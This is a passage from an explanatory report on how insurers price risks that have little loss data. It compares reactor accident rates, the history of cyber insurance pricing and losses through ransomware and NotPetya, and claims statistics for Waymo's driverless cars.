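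Each observed rate is two to five times the study's estimate. With so few accidents, the difference could still be due to chance. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, the probability of three or more accidents in 20,000 reactor-years would be about 8%. The rates also depend on what counts as a core melt, and would be higher if they included the smaller accidents of the 1960s, such as the one at Lagoona Beach that cost the pools nearly $2 million.

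In 1980 GAO suggested to the liability insurance pools that the operating record of every nuclear plant in the world might provide an actuarial basis. The pools' representatives replied that this record would not be enough for them to judge the safety of nuclear power. They also regarded Three Mile Island as a single incident that did not mean there would be others.

The case for leaving out Chernobyl is strong. Its reactor, a Soviet design that no American power plant used, became unstable at low power and had no Western-style containment building. Its operators had also disabled safety systems for a test. The NRC concluded afterwards that its rules needed no immediate changes. But operators at Three Mile Island had also overridden a working safety system. The missing containment matters less to a property insurer than to a liability insurer, because a melted core destroys the reactor whether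 or not radioactivity escapes.

Fukushima is harder to exclude. Its reactors were an American design, and about twenty reactors in the United States had the same type of containment. The cores melted because the plant lost the electricity that ran its cooling systems. The argument for excluding the accident is that few American sites could experience a tsunami on that scale, but a flood, a storm or an earthquake could cause the same loss of power elsewhere. In 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for a long loss of power, which implies that it considered the accident relevant to them. Those improvements are a reason to expect fewer accidents in future than the record suggests.

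Anyone who removes an accident from the class should also remove the years that similar reactors ran safely. For Chernobyl, removing those years changes the total little, as the table shows, and the observed rate falls by about a third. A larger bias can arise if analysts look for reasons why each accident was special but never do the same for the years without accidents.

The choice between these classes has a limited effect on the price of property insurance. On $500 million of cover, the expected annual cost of a total loss is $25,000 per reactor if the annual chance is 1 in 20,000, and $125,000 if it is 1 in 4,000. These are 4% and 19% of the roughly $662,000 per reactor that the South Texas owners paid for that amount of cover. Uncertainty within a single class has a larger effect. One accident in 5,000 reactor-years is statistically consistent with a true rate as high as 1 in 900, which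 would raise the expected cost to about $557,000, or 84% of the premium.

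## Cyber insurance: borrowed rates and a changing threat

Cyber insurers had claims within a few years, while reactor insurers have waited decades for enough accidents to test their prices. But criminals kept changing their methods, so a long record of one kind of loss was poor evidence about the next kind.

### Pricing the first policies

In 1997 the insurance broker Steve Haase led the creation of the Internet Security Liability policy, which the American insurer AIG underwrote for companies starting to do business online. Haase had no claims data. According to getAbstract's summary of Wolff's *Cyberinsurance Policy*, a history of the market, premiums started at $2,500 a year. Companies certified by the National Computer Security Association paid 25% less. The discount implied that certified companies would cost a quarter less to insure, but nobody had measured whether they did.

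AIG also wanted to cover the income a company loses when attackers flood its website with traffic and knock it offline. Woods and Wolff, in *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer*, quote the AIG executive Ty Sagalow on how the company set the price. His team assumed that a customer could prove its lost income in the same way as after a fire, which let AIG use fire insurance's tested method of settling claims. To estimate the loss rate, the team asked companies' technology chiefs how the length and frequency of these attacks would compare with those of fires, and "of course it was a complete guess".

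Other insurers started from different products. Chubb expected most claims to concern what companies published online. In *The First Internet Liability Insurance Policy*, James recalled designing a rival policy as a broker in 1997. Technology insurers refused the risk, so James turned to media insurers and staged a "war game" to try to break the client's website. The reference class depended on whether the underwriter saw an internet company as a publisher or as a business at risk of fire.

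AIG reportedly reached $100 million in cyber insurance sales around the turn of the century, with a loss ratio of 11%. By 2001 it was offering limits of up to $25 million and discounts to customers who used certain antivirus programs, according to Insurance Journal (2001). Insurers mostly took the low loss ratio as a reason to sell more, though it could have meant that prices were several times too high or that serious losses had not yet arrived.

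### What insurers told their regulators

American insurers usually have to file their wording, application forms and rates with each state before they sell a policy. In *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies*, Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues (2019) used these filings to study how insurers priced cyber risk. They searched the regulators' database for "cyber", "security" and "privacy" and downloaded 235 approved filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California, dated 2007 to 2017. Few were complete. The sample included 34 different security questionnaires, 56 explanations of how the insurer set its prices, and 69 different rate schedules. The researchers sorted the contents of each document by theme.

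Many insurers began by admitting that they had no credible history of losses. The researchers found five ways of filling the gap.

| Basis for the price | Example from a filing |
|---|---|
| Outside data | An insurer took the frequency of attacks from surveys, including one of computer crime in 2011, and part of the cost from published repair rates |
| Guesswork | An insurer set deductibles at "what we believe to be an appropriate level" |
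| Competitors' prices | An insurer developed its rates by "analyzing the rates of the main competitors" and using its own judgement |
| Underwriters' experience | An insurer relied on underwriters who "collectively have over 40 years' experience" |
| Other kinds of insurance | An insurer took its claims trend from ten years of fiduciary liability claims |

Fiduciary liability insurance covers people accused of mismanaging a pension or benefit plan, which has little to do with hacking. The insurer chose it because it had "a similar limit profile and expected development pattern", meaning the policies were of similar size and the claims should take a similar time to emerge. These are reasonable grounds for borrowing a settlement pattern, but weak grounds for borrowing a trend in the frequency and cost of claims, as the insurer did.

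Only a few insurers trusted their own experience enough to build a pricing model on it. One wrote that "we have not experienced any claims over the past three years". Around 500 insurers were selling some form of cyber cover by then, and insurance professionals told the researchers that copying competitors was common and appropriate. In *The State of Cybersecurity and Opportunities for Cyber Insurance*, a talk to a government advisory council, Romanosky (2022) translated one such explanation as "We're using someone else's guess."

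The 69 rate schedules fell into four groups.

| Type of rate schedule | Number |
|---|---|
| Flat rate, the same for every customer | 15 |
| Flat rate, varied by broad hazard group | 4 |
| Rate based on the customer's size, with standard adjustments such as industry and claims history | 11 |
| The same, with further adjustments for security | 39 |

The sample leaves out rates from the surplus lines market, where insurers can sell cover without state approval of their prices. Surplus lines have since become the larger part of the market.

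### Two filed rates, step by step

The flat rates were mostly for small businesses. In one example from Romanosky's talk, the insurer assumed that 0.20% of customers would suffer a computer attack each year, at an average cost of $49,800. It kept 35% of the premium for expenses and profit:

pure premium = 0.20% × $49,800 = $99.60

premium = $99.60 / 0.65 = $153

A dental practice and an online shop would pay the same $153. By the 3/n rule, the insurer would need 1,500 policy-years without an attack to show that the frequency was no higher than the assumed 0.20%.

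For larger customers, most insurers used a base rate tied to revenue or assets. An earlier presentation by Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, also called *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, reproduced tables from the filings. A company with up to $100 million in assets paid a base premium of $5,000 for a $1 million limit, while one with $100 billion paid $45,000, nine times as much for at least a thousand times the assets.

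The insurer then multiplied the base premium by a factor for the limit. The factors were 1.000 for $1 million, 2.987 for $5 million, 4.786 for $10 million and 8.925 for $25 million. These numbers look like the product of a large claims study, but one formula reproduces every factor in the table to three decimal places:

factor = (limit / $1 million)<sup>0.68</sup>

Each doubling of the limit raises the premium by 60%. Actuaries call this a Riebesell curve and often use it where large claims are scarce, because it needs only one constant. If premiums were proportional to expected losses, an exponent of 0.68 would mean that the chance of a loss exceeding a given size is proportional to that size raised to the power −0.32. Nearly half of incidents that cost more than $1 million (10<sup>−0.32</sup>, or 48%) would then also cost more than $10 million. The insurer may not have believed this, since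 part of the price was presumably a charge for capital. Another insurer in the study took its limit factors from a professional liability policy. *Cyberinsurance pricing models* found very little academic work on such factors for cyber risk.

Further factors adjusted for industry and security. Accountants, farmers and construction companies paid 0.85 times the standard rate, while hospitals, universities and government agencies paid 1.20 times. A customer that had a written security policy and reviewed it every year received a 10% to 20% discount, and one that did neither paid 10% to 20% more. If one insurer used all of these tables, a medical group with $200 million in assets would pay the following for a $5 million limit:

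$7,000 × 2.987 × 1.20 = $25,091

This premium could range from about $20,100 to $30,100, depending on the company's security answers. A construction company of the same size would pay $17,773 before the security adjustment.

### Why data breaches were a poor guide to ransomware

Most of these rates reflected losses from data breaches. By 2007 more than half of American states required companies to notify people whose personal data they had lost. Criminals were stealing payment card numbers on a large scale, including 45.6 million from the retailer TJX. The cost of a breach depended largely on how many records the company held and whether its customers sued. Large retailers, hospitals and technology companies had the most to lose and bought most of the cover, while barely 5% of manufacturers had any.

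Romanosky and colleagues found that application forms contained detailed questions about the amount and type of personal data an applicant held, but few about its computer systems or its dependence on them. Only one form included a question about how much the applicant spent on security.

In a ransomware attack, criminals encrypt a company's files and demand payment to unlock them. The loss is mainly the ransom, the cost of restoring the systems and the income lost in the meantime. It can be just as large for a company with hardly any customer data. A construction company got its 15% discount because it had few records to steal, but, like a hospital, it couldn't work without its computers. The attackers were also willing to target small companies.

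Breach claims depended on notification costs and lawsuits, whereas criminals chose the size of a ransom. Some ransomware groups reportedly look for a victim's insurance policy before deciding how much to demand, so buying a higher limit can increase the loss. Airline and reactor insurers did not have this problem, because a policy's limit does not affect the damage caused by a storm or a faulty valve.

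The price was out of date, but the policy wording was broad enough that insurers had to pay. About a third of the policies in the study covered extortion or ransom, although almost half excluded it, and many covered lost income. Insurers had added this coverage to breach protection when such claims were rare.

AIG's claims showed early signs of the change. AIG's *Cyber insurance claims* (2018) reported that its specialist staff had handled the equivalent of one claim per working day in 2017. AIG (2019) reported that fraud through compromised business email made up 23% of the claims it received in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2018, up from 11% a year earlier. Ransomware made up 18%, and data breaches by hackers and by careless employees made up 14% each. But these percentages were based on the number of claims, not their size, and the average ransom was about to rise sharply.

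### Loss ratios and repricing

State regulators publish cyber insurance results through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The table's loss ratios for 2024 come from NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025), and the rest come from Woods and Wolff, who took them from NAIC reports. The five insurers in the table had about half of the American market in 2018 and a little over a quarter in 2024.

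| Insurer | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chubb | 29% | 28% | 61% | 77% | 54% | 36% |
| AXA | 57% | 66% | 98% | 87% | 66% | 36% |
| AIG | 36% | 55% | 101% | 131% | 48% | 49% |
| Travelers | 23% | 32% | 86% | 73% | 35% | 54% |
| CNA | 27% | 33% | 106% | 88% | 27% | 75% |
| All five, weighted by premium | 36% | 43% | 85% | 88% | 50% | 48% |

An ordinary rate review would have misled insurers in 2018. With a target loss ratio of 65%, as in the flat-rate filing, that year's 36% would have indicated a price cut of 44%, but the 85% recorded two years later would have indicated an increase of 31%. More data on past claims would not have helped, because ransomware losses came from a different process. One insurer told researchers that it had rebuilt its ransomware model after the losses of 2020 "from my understanding and not from real data".

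Insurers then raised prices quickly. According to the NAIC, premiums at US-based insurers rose from $2.75 billion in 2020 to $7.26 billion in 2022, while the number of policies fell slightly, from 4.02 million to 3.91 million. The average premium per policy rose from $685 to $1,856. This average is only a rough guide to price, because more than half of all policies are small additions to other policies and bring in very little premium.

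Much of this happened outside the filed-rate system that Romanosky and colleagues studied. Between 2020 and 2022, surplus lines premiums rose nearly sixfold, from $0.74 billion to $4.27 billion, while premiums on policies with state-approved rates rose by less than half. Surplus lines insurers can change prices without waiting for approval, which is an advantage when the threat changes every year.

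Market sentiment changed almost as quickly as prices. In late 2021, Leader's Edge (2021) reported that the rating agency AM Best had called the prospects for US cyber insurers "grim". But the five insurers' combined loss ratio fell to 50% the next year. Prices later fell too, and in 2024 total US cyber premiums, including those written by foreign insurers, dropped for the first time, by 7%.

The industry's loss ratio rose from 48.7% in 2024 to 53.0% in 2025, its first time above 50% since the ransomware surge, according to AM Best figures reported by Reinsurance News. Prices in the United States still fell in the first quarter of 2026, the eighth straight quarter of cuts, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026) reported that total premiums rose from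 $7.1 billion to $7.5 billion in 2025, and attributed most of the increase to one insurer moving existing business into the country.

Claims are also changing again, from ransomware towards lawsuits by customers and other outsiders. Lawsuits take longer to settle than ransomware claims, and insurers often set aside too little for them, so the 53% may rise as the 2025 claims mature. Insurers priced this kind of loss in the years of the data breaches, but they may have to relearn how.

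### NotPetya and silent cover

On 27 June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world. It looked like ransomware but destroyed data permanently. The American and British governments later blamed the Russian military. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion, of which insurers covered about $3 billion.

Only $300 million of that fell on policies that expressly covered cyber losses. The other $2.7 billion fell under silent cover, mostly in property policies whose underwriters had not charged for malware. For comparison, US-based insurers collected $2.25 billion in premiums for all their cyber policies in 2019. Even perfect pricing of cyber policies would have accounted for only a tenth of the event's insured cost.

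Some property insurers had responded to the risk of computer attacks. Claims Journal (2015) reported that most insurers were reluctant to cover property damage from hacking because there was almost no data on its cost, and that some were excluding damage to infrastructure from standard policies. Others left their wording unchanged, and so covered, without charging for it, damage that specialists would not insure.

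### The Merck dispute and war exclusions

The largest dispute involved the American drug company Merck, which claimed about $1.4 billion after NotPetya disabled tens of thousands of its computers. Merck's property policies covered damage, including damage to data and software, from any cause they did not exclude. The insurers relied on an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government.

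A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in a decision that became public in January 2022. The judge reasoned that the exclusion referred to traditional warfare, and that insurers had kept essentially the same wording for years despite knowing that states carried out cyberattacks. An appeals court agreed in May 2023, and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case. The food company Mondelez had settled a similar claim of about $100 million against Zurich in 2022.

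The insurers had borrowed a war exclusion shaped by a century of damage to ships and buildings. It worked well when soldiers or aircraft caused the damage and everyone knew who had sent them. But a cyberattack can harm companies far from any conflict, and a government may take months to say who was responsible.

*Silent No More* (Banham, 2019) describes disputes of this kind, which had already drawn regulators' attention. In 2019 Lloyd's told its underwriters to state whether each policy covered or excluded cyber losses, starting with property policies in 2020. Change was slow elsewhere. Woods and Wolff cite a 2020 review of 48 traditional German policies that still found considerable silent cover. Since March 2023 Lloyd's has also required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function.

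Naming or excluding a risk lets insurers charge for it in one place and keep one event from triggering several policies, as the nuclear exclusions of 1958 did. Insurers have begun to do the same with AI. Nuclear insurers sold a separate policy for what they excluded from ordinary ones, but insurers sell little cover for a state-backed attack on a whole country, so the new war exclusions mainly leave customers to bear that loss.

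### Accumulation models and the CrowdStrike outage

Even when policies exclude war, an accident or criminal attack can affect thousands of customers at once. Insurers estimate the losses from such events with accumulation models. The modeller lists possible events, such as the failure of a cloud provider or the spread of a virus, and assumes how often each happens, which customers it would affect and what they would claim after deductibles and limits. The model then simulates many thousands of years. Gallagher's *Do actuaries dream of cyber cats* explains that many regulators require insurers to hold enough capital to cover a loss with an annual probability of about 0.5%.

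Cyber modellers have to assume how often events will occur, whereas hurricane modellers can check their frequencies against more than a century of storms. Woods and Wolff quote a description of the leading cyber models as having "an extended tail and a high degree of uncertainty". They also suggest that some assumptions are too pessimistic, such as those that ignore how cloud companies spread services over many data centres.

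In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and grounded thousands of flights. Within days the modelling firm CyberCube estimated that cyber insurers would pay between $400 million and $1.5 billion. Global cyber premiums were almost $15 billion that year, so the estimated payouts equalled roughly 3% to 10% of premiums. The top of CyberCube's range was nearly four times the bottom even though the cause and the number of computers were public, so a forecast of an event that has not happened must be less certain still.

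The outage was a mild test of the models' worst cases. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under an hour and a half, and no data was destroyed. Woods and Wolff note that standard policies typically pay only when an outage lasts at least eight hours. Policies that cover only attacks would have paid nothing for a faulty update. Cyber insurers' loss ratio for the year stayed below 50%. An event with the same reach that also erased data, as NotPetya did, would have been far more expensive. Even so, the outage showed that one supplier's mistake could interrupt businesses in many industries on the same morning.

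Insurers pass much of the remaining catastrophe risk to others. According to the NAIC, they ceded between 50% and 65% of global cyber premiums to reinsurers in 2022, and the five largest reinsurers took about 62% of the market. Since 2023 insurers have also sold catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Swiss Re's first cyber bond pays out if insured losses across the American cyber market exceed $9 billion, more than US-based insurers collected in cyber premiums in 2023. Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* put such bonds at over $1.3 billion in 2025, and reported that AM Best expected only modest growth because loss history was so limited. The bonds provide another market price for catastrophe risk, but investors get their probabilities from the same kind of model.

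### Can insurers price cyber losses statistically?

There is a good case that insurers can price cyber risk for small companies from claims data. US-based insurers received nearly 50,000 cyber claims in 2024 on 4.4 million policies, a frequency of about 1.1%. The number of claims is about 46 times the 1,082 that the stricter credibility rule requires. Woods and Wolff argue that small companies' risks are also more alike than those of large companies, because small companies tend to use the same few commercial products while large ones build their own systems. Newer insurers scan a customer's systems over the internet instead of relying on a questionnaire, and they rarely complain about a lack of data. Woods works for one of these insurers, Coalition, but the argument that small companies have similar risks does not depend on that.

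The case is much weaker for large companies. Excess policies, which provide the upper layers of their cover, brought in 31% of premium in 2024, but insurers closed only 514 claims on them with a payment, less than half the 1,082 that the credibility rule requires. The true requirement would be higher, because large claims vary much more in size than small ones. Almost a third of the market's premium therefore depends on the limit factors and on judgement.

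Attackers adapt, so even good data goes out of date. If only the last two or three years resemble the next one, an insurer never has more than two or three years of useful data, however long it has been in business. Changes can also favour insurers. The average ransom paid by American clients of the broker Aon fell by 77% in 2024, so a rate based on 2023 ransoms would have been too high. But Asia Insurance Post reported concern that AI models such as Anthropic's partly released Mythos would let attackers find software flaws faster than companies can repair them.

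*The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution*, by Woods, Moore and Simpson, uses the filed rates of 26 insurers to infer the losses that would justify them. The approach resembles averaging a crowd's guesses, which the statistician Francis Galton found in 1907 could come within 1% of an ox's weight. It is a sensible use of scarce evidence, but Galton's crowd guessed separately, while some insurers copied their competitors. The method may therefore recover a shared guess plus some loadings.

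### Did insurers reduce the risk or only price it?

Economists have long hoped that insurers would make companies safer by charging them less for good security. Some early cyber insurers tried to do this, and one estimated in 2000 that the best cyber insurers spent up to 30 cents of each premium dollar on helping customers prevent losses. As more insurers entered the market, customers chose those with the shortest questionnaires and the fewest requirements, and insurers stopped asking for much.

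After 2020, many insurers began refusing to cover companies that did not require a second proof of identity at login. One insurer warned customers about weaknesses that ransomware groups were exploiting, and reported a 65% drop in ransomware claims between April and September 2020. This is a before-and-after comparison, so changes in the attackers' behaviour may account for some of the drop.

Multiplying each of the five insurers' loss ratios by its premium gives combined losses of about $1.37 billion in 2021 and $0.99 billion in 2022, while premiums rose from $1.55 billion to $1.98 billion. If losses had stayed the same, the higher premiums alone would have cut the loss ratio from 88% to 69%. The fall in losses accounts for the rest of the drop to 50%. By this rough estimate, repricing explains about half of the recovery, and better security can explain at most the other half. Woods and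 Wolff warned that the war in Ukraine may also have disrupted ransomware groups in 2022.

Insurers have had a clearer effect on the response to attacks than on prevention. They give customers access to approved lawyers and investigators, negotiate lower fees and monitor the quality of the work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025) concluded that most policies still encourage companies to manage the consequences of an attack more than to prevent one. Cover for ransoms may also attract attackers. AXA stopped offering it on new policies in France in 2021 after French officials raised this concern.

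Romanosky told the advisory council in 2022 that insurers still did not know which security measures reduce losses most. He proposed matching answers on application forms with later claims, both of which insurers already have. Without that comparison, a discount for good security is an estimate not based on claims data, like the 25% discount AIG offered in 1997.

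## Automated vehicles: human drivers as the benchmark

Human driving changes slowly, and insurers have claims data covering hundreds of billions of miles, whereas cyber criminals changed their methods faster than insurers could collect claims. Automated vehicles use the same streets as human-driven cars and have the same kinds of crashes, and the people they hit claim for the same kinds of harm. The first insurers of aircraft, reactors and websites had no existing risk this similar to compare with.

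Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis and publishes its mileage. Its competitors rarely or never publish theirs. When it announced a research partnership with the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo (2022) argued that ordinary studies of past claims would not work because driverless cars had been in too few collisions and premiums would come to depend on the vehicle instead of the driver. The partners got around the shortage of collisions by measuring how far Waymo's claims fell below the number human drivers would have had.

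### The Swiss Re studies

Both Waymo and Swiss Re studies counted third-party liability claims, which other people make against a car's insurer for injury or property damage. The first, which Waymo (2023) announced, covered 3.8 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Phoenix. The human baseline came from Swiss Re's records of more than 600,000 claims and 125 billion miles.

The researchers adjusted the human baseline for where Waymo drives, because claims are more frequent in some neighbourhoods than in others. Suppose Waymo drives 70% of its miles in a district where human drivers have four property claims per million miles, and 30% in one where they have two. The fair benchmark is then 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.4 claims per million miles, whatever the city-wide average.

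Human drivers in matching areas had 1.11 injury claims and 3.26 property claims per million miles. Waymo had no injury claims and 0.78 property claims per million miles, which is 76% fewer property claims than the human drivers had. At the human rate, Waymo's 3.8 million miles would have produced about 4.2 injury claims, and the chance of seeing none would have been e^(−4.2), or about 1.5%. The 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.79 per million miles for Waymo's injury claim rate. The study therefore showed that this rate was lower than the human rate, but the true reduction could have been as small as 29%.

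The second study, by Luigi Di Lillo of Swiss Re and colleagues, appeared in December 2024. It covered 25.3 million Waymo miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, with a human baseline of more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles. It added a second baseline of human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Many of these have automatic braking and other driver aids, so comparing Waymo with all human-driven cars would partly credit its software for the benefits of newer equipment.

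| Type of claim | Waymo claims | Expected from human drivers | Reduction against all cars | Reduction against newer cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% | 90% |

Newer cars make little difference to the result. Waymo staff co-wrote both studies, and the matching by place is imperfect. Jang (2026) points out in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* that motor insurers record where the policyholder lives, which is not always where the car is driven. If a suburban commuter hits someone in central San Francisco, the claim is added to the suburb's record.

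### How much two injury claims can prove

The 92% reduction rests on two claims. The exact 95% confidence interval for a count of two runs from the expected number that would produce two or more claims only 2.5% of the time, which is 0.24, to the number that would produce two or fewer only 2.5% of the time, which is 7.22. Dividing by the mileage gives the range for the claim rate:

0.24 / 25.3 = 0.01 injury claims per million miles

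7.22 / 25.3 = 0.29 injury claims per million miles

The human rate was 26 / 25.3, or 1.03. The true reduction could therefore be anywhere from 72% to 99%. For the nine property claims, the same method gives a range of 78% to 95%.

If an injury claim costs $30,000 on average, a human driver's pure premium for injuries is about 3.1 cents a mile. Waymo's is 0.24 cents on the central estimate, but could be as low as 0.03 cents or as high as 0.86 cents. An insurer could use this evidence to defend a large discount from the human price, but not to tell whether the right price is nearer a quarter or a hundredth of it. At its observed claim rate, Waymo would have to drive about 13.7 billion miles to produce the 1,082 claims that the stricter credibility rule requires.

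### The record to 2026

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, has since made its own comparison using police reports. From 2021 until June 2025, companies had to report driverless crashes to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), even when the damage was trivial. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, reduced 1,692 of these reports to 736 separate crashes on public roads. They then judged from each account whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors and the company name on its side.

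Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas and years had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Its injury crash rate was 81% lower. The judgements were subjective, but Teoh and colleagues counted doubtful cases against Waymo.

Waymo has published results for 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, using police-reported crashes for the human benchmark.

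| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The last row implies about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. Despite the small count, the exact interval for the reduction is fairly narrow, at 85% to 99%, because the expected number of crashes under the human benchmark is now large.

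These results are for Waymo and are weak evidence about its competitors. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless crash rates in San Francisco. Waymo had 14.1 crashes per million miles, while Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had 58.6 in its pilot and 63.9 in its commercial service. The human benchmarks ranged from 15.5 to 50.5, depending on the source of the ride-hailing data. Cruise's crash rate therefore looked about four times the human rate against the lowest benchmark, but only slightly higher against the highest.

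Nobody can calculate a crash rate for companies that don't publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing the mix of crash types, such as collisions at junctions, among all the companies that report to NHTSA. An underwriter can use this mix to estimate what kind of claims to expect, but not how many.

### How the result depends on the human baseline

Waymo and IIHS disagree most about San Francisco. The table shows the injury crashes per million miles that each gives for human drivers and for Waymo.

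| City | Human, IIHS | Waymo, IIHS | Reduction | Human, Waymo's page | Waymo, Waymo's page | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 0.25 | 81% | 1.95 | 0.56 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 0.31 | 76% | 6.71 | 0.67 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 0.39 | 77% | 2.49 | 0.86 | 65% |

Human drivers in San Francisco have injury crashes slightly less often than those in Phoenix according to IIHS, but more than three times as often according to Waymo. Part of this difference comes from unreported crashes. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so it multiplies the police figure by 1/0.68, or 1.47, which would raise 1.27 to 1.87. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, because IIHS used the whole urbanised area around the city, while Waymo used the city's own rate and gave more weight to the streets where its cars drive most.

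Waymo's figure is probably the better guide to the streets its taxis use, but the IIHS figure requires fewer adjustments. An insurer can use either, as long as it applies each reduction to the baseline that reduction was measured against. Taking 90% off the IIHS rate would give 0.13 injury crashes per million miles, about a fifth of the 0.67 that Waymo reports.

The definition of a crash matters just as much. Waymo's 50 million driverless miles in the IIHS study produced 372 reported incidents on public roads, or 7.4 per million, which is 83% above the human rate for crashes reported to police. Counting only the incidents that a reasonable person might have reported gives the 68% reduction, and counting only the 25 that the researchers were confident about gives an 88% reduction.

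Liability claims are an even narrower measure, because an insurer pays only when its customer is responsible. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 crashes. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only about 40% less often. This helps explain why the Swiss Re studies found a larger reduction in injury claims than IIHS found in injury crashes. Liability claims are the right measure for a liability insurer, but a company insuring the cars against damage also has to pay when somebody else hits them and cannot be made to pay.

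Waymo's driverless cars did not use motorways during the IIHS study period, so Teoh and colleagues removed motorway crashes and mileage from the human figures. Motorways had accounted for about 22% of the human drivers' police-reported crashes. Swiss Re's human claims include motorway driving, which has fewer crashes per mile, so its comparison should make Waymo look slightly worse. Allianz's *Safety, trust, and liability* warns that automated vehicles may perform well on highways and less well in dense cities. Waymo's record comes almost entirely from cities, so it is weak evidence about collisions at motorway speeds. In August 2026 Waymo was preparing to test driverless cars on motorways in Dallas.

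About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crash data had nobody inside, which also reduces injuries. Crashes involving empty cars caused only property damage 81% of the time, compared with 55% for occupied cars. For the same reason, airlines in the 1930s paid separate premiums per aeroplane mile and per passenger mile, and a robotaxi insurer could charge the same way.

The human baseline also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues argued that Waymo can legitimately be compared with either how people actually drive or how well they could drive. An insurer that bases robotaxi premiums on ordinary car premiums needs the first comparison, because ordinary premiums already include the cost of bad drivers. A regulator deciding whether to allow the cars may prefer the second.

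### Why deaths take so many more miles

In 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to go to prove itself on fatal crashes. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet was no worse, they needed:

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) = 275 million miles without a death

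The 3/n rule can be solved for n, the number of miles a fleet must drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The answer is about 275 million miles, which a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would cover in about 12.5 years. If the fleet had a death rate similar to that of human drivers, estimating the rate to within 20% would require observing (1.96/0.20)², or 96, deaths over 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a fleet was 20% safer than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles.

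*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticized RAND and two companies for relying on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposed a method for zero to ten deaths. Better statistics help with interpretation, but a record of no deaths still means little until a fleet has driven far enough that about three deaths would be expected at the human rate.

Google's cars had covered about 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote. Waymo has now almost reached 275 million, mostly carrying paying passengers. But the test assumes no deaths, and it is unclear which deaths to count. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person. This was a fatal crash involving a Waymo, but Waymo's insurer would have little reason to pay for it.

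The IIHS study recorded no fatal Waymo crashes in 50 million miles. Human drivers had 4,895 in 222 billion miles, or about 1.1 per 50 million, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of recording none. Testing against a stricter human standard would take more driving. Kalra and Paddock noted that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. If sober drivers do nearly all the driving, their death rate is about 0.64 per 100 million miles, and showing that a fleet matches it would take about 466 million miles without a death.

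### New cities and new software

An insurer usually has to set a price before automated vehicles arrive in a city. Jang used 648 Waymo crashes from June 2025 to April 2026, most of them minor, to see how far one city's record can support a price in another. The credibility weight, Z, determines how much each city's own rate counts relative to the average of 5.59 crashes per million miles.

| City | Crashes | Estimated miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles | Z | Blended rate |
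|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

These weights imply that a city needs about 56 million miles before its own record counts for half of its estimate. The differences between cities are probably smaller than they look, because Jang divided the miles according to each city's share of Waymo's lifetime mileage, 40% for Phoenix and 6% for Austin. Waymo's later totals imply shares of about 26% and 11% in the first half of 2026.

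Jang then used road layouts, population and past crashes to measure how similar cities are, so that a price for Boston could draw mostly on data from San Francisco. Jang tested the measure by removing each city in turn and predicting its crashes from the rest, and it did no better than treating all the cities as equally similar. Jang estimated from simulations that it would take about twelve cities to tell whether the measure helps. The forecast for Miami ranged from 0.05 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, which is too wide a range to set a price.

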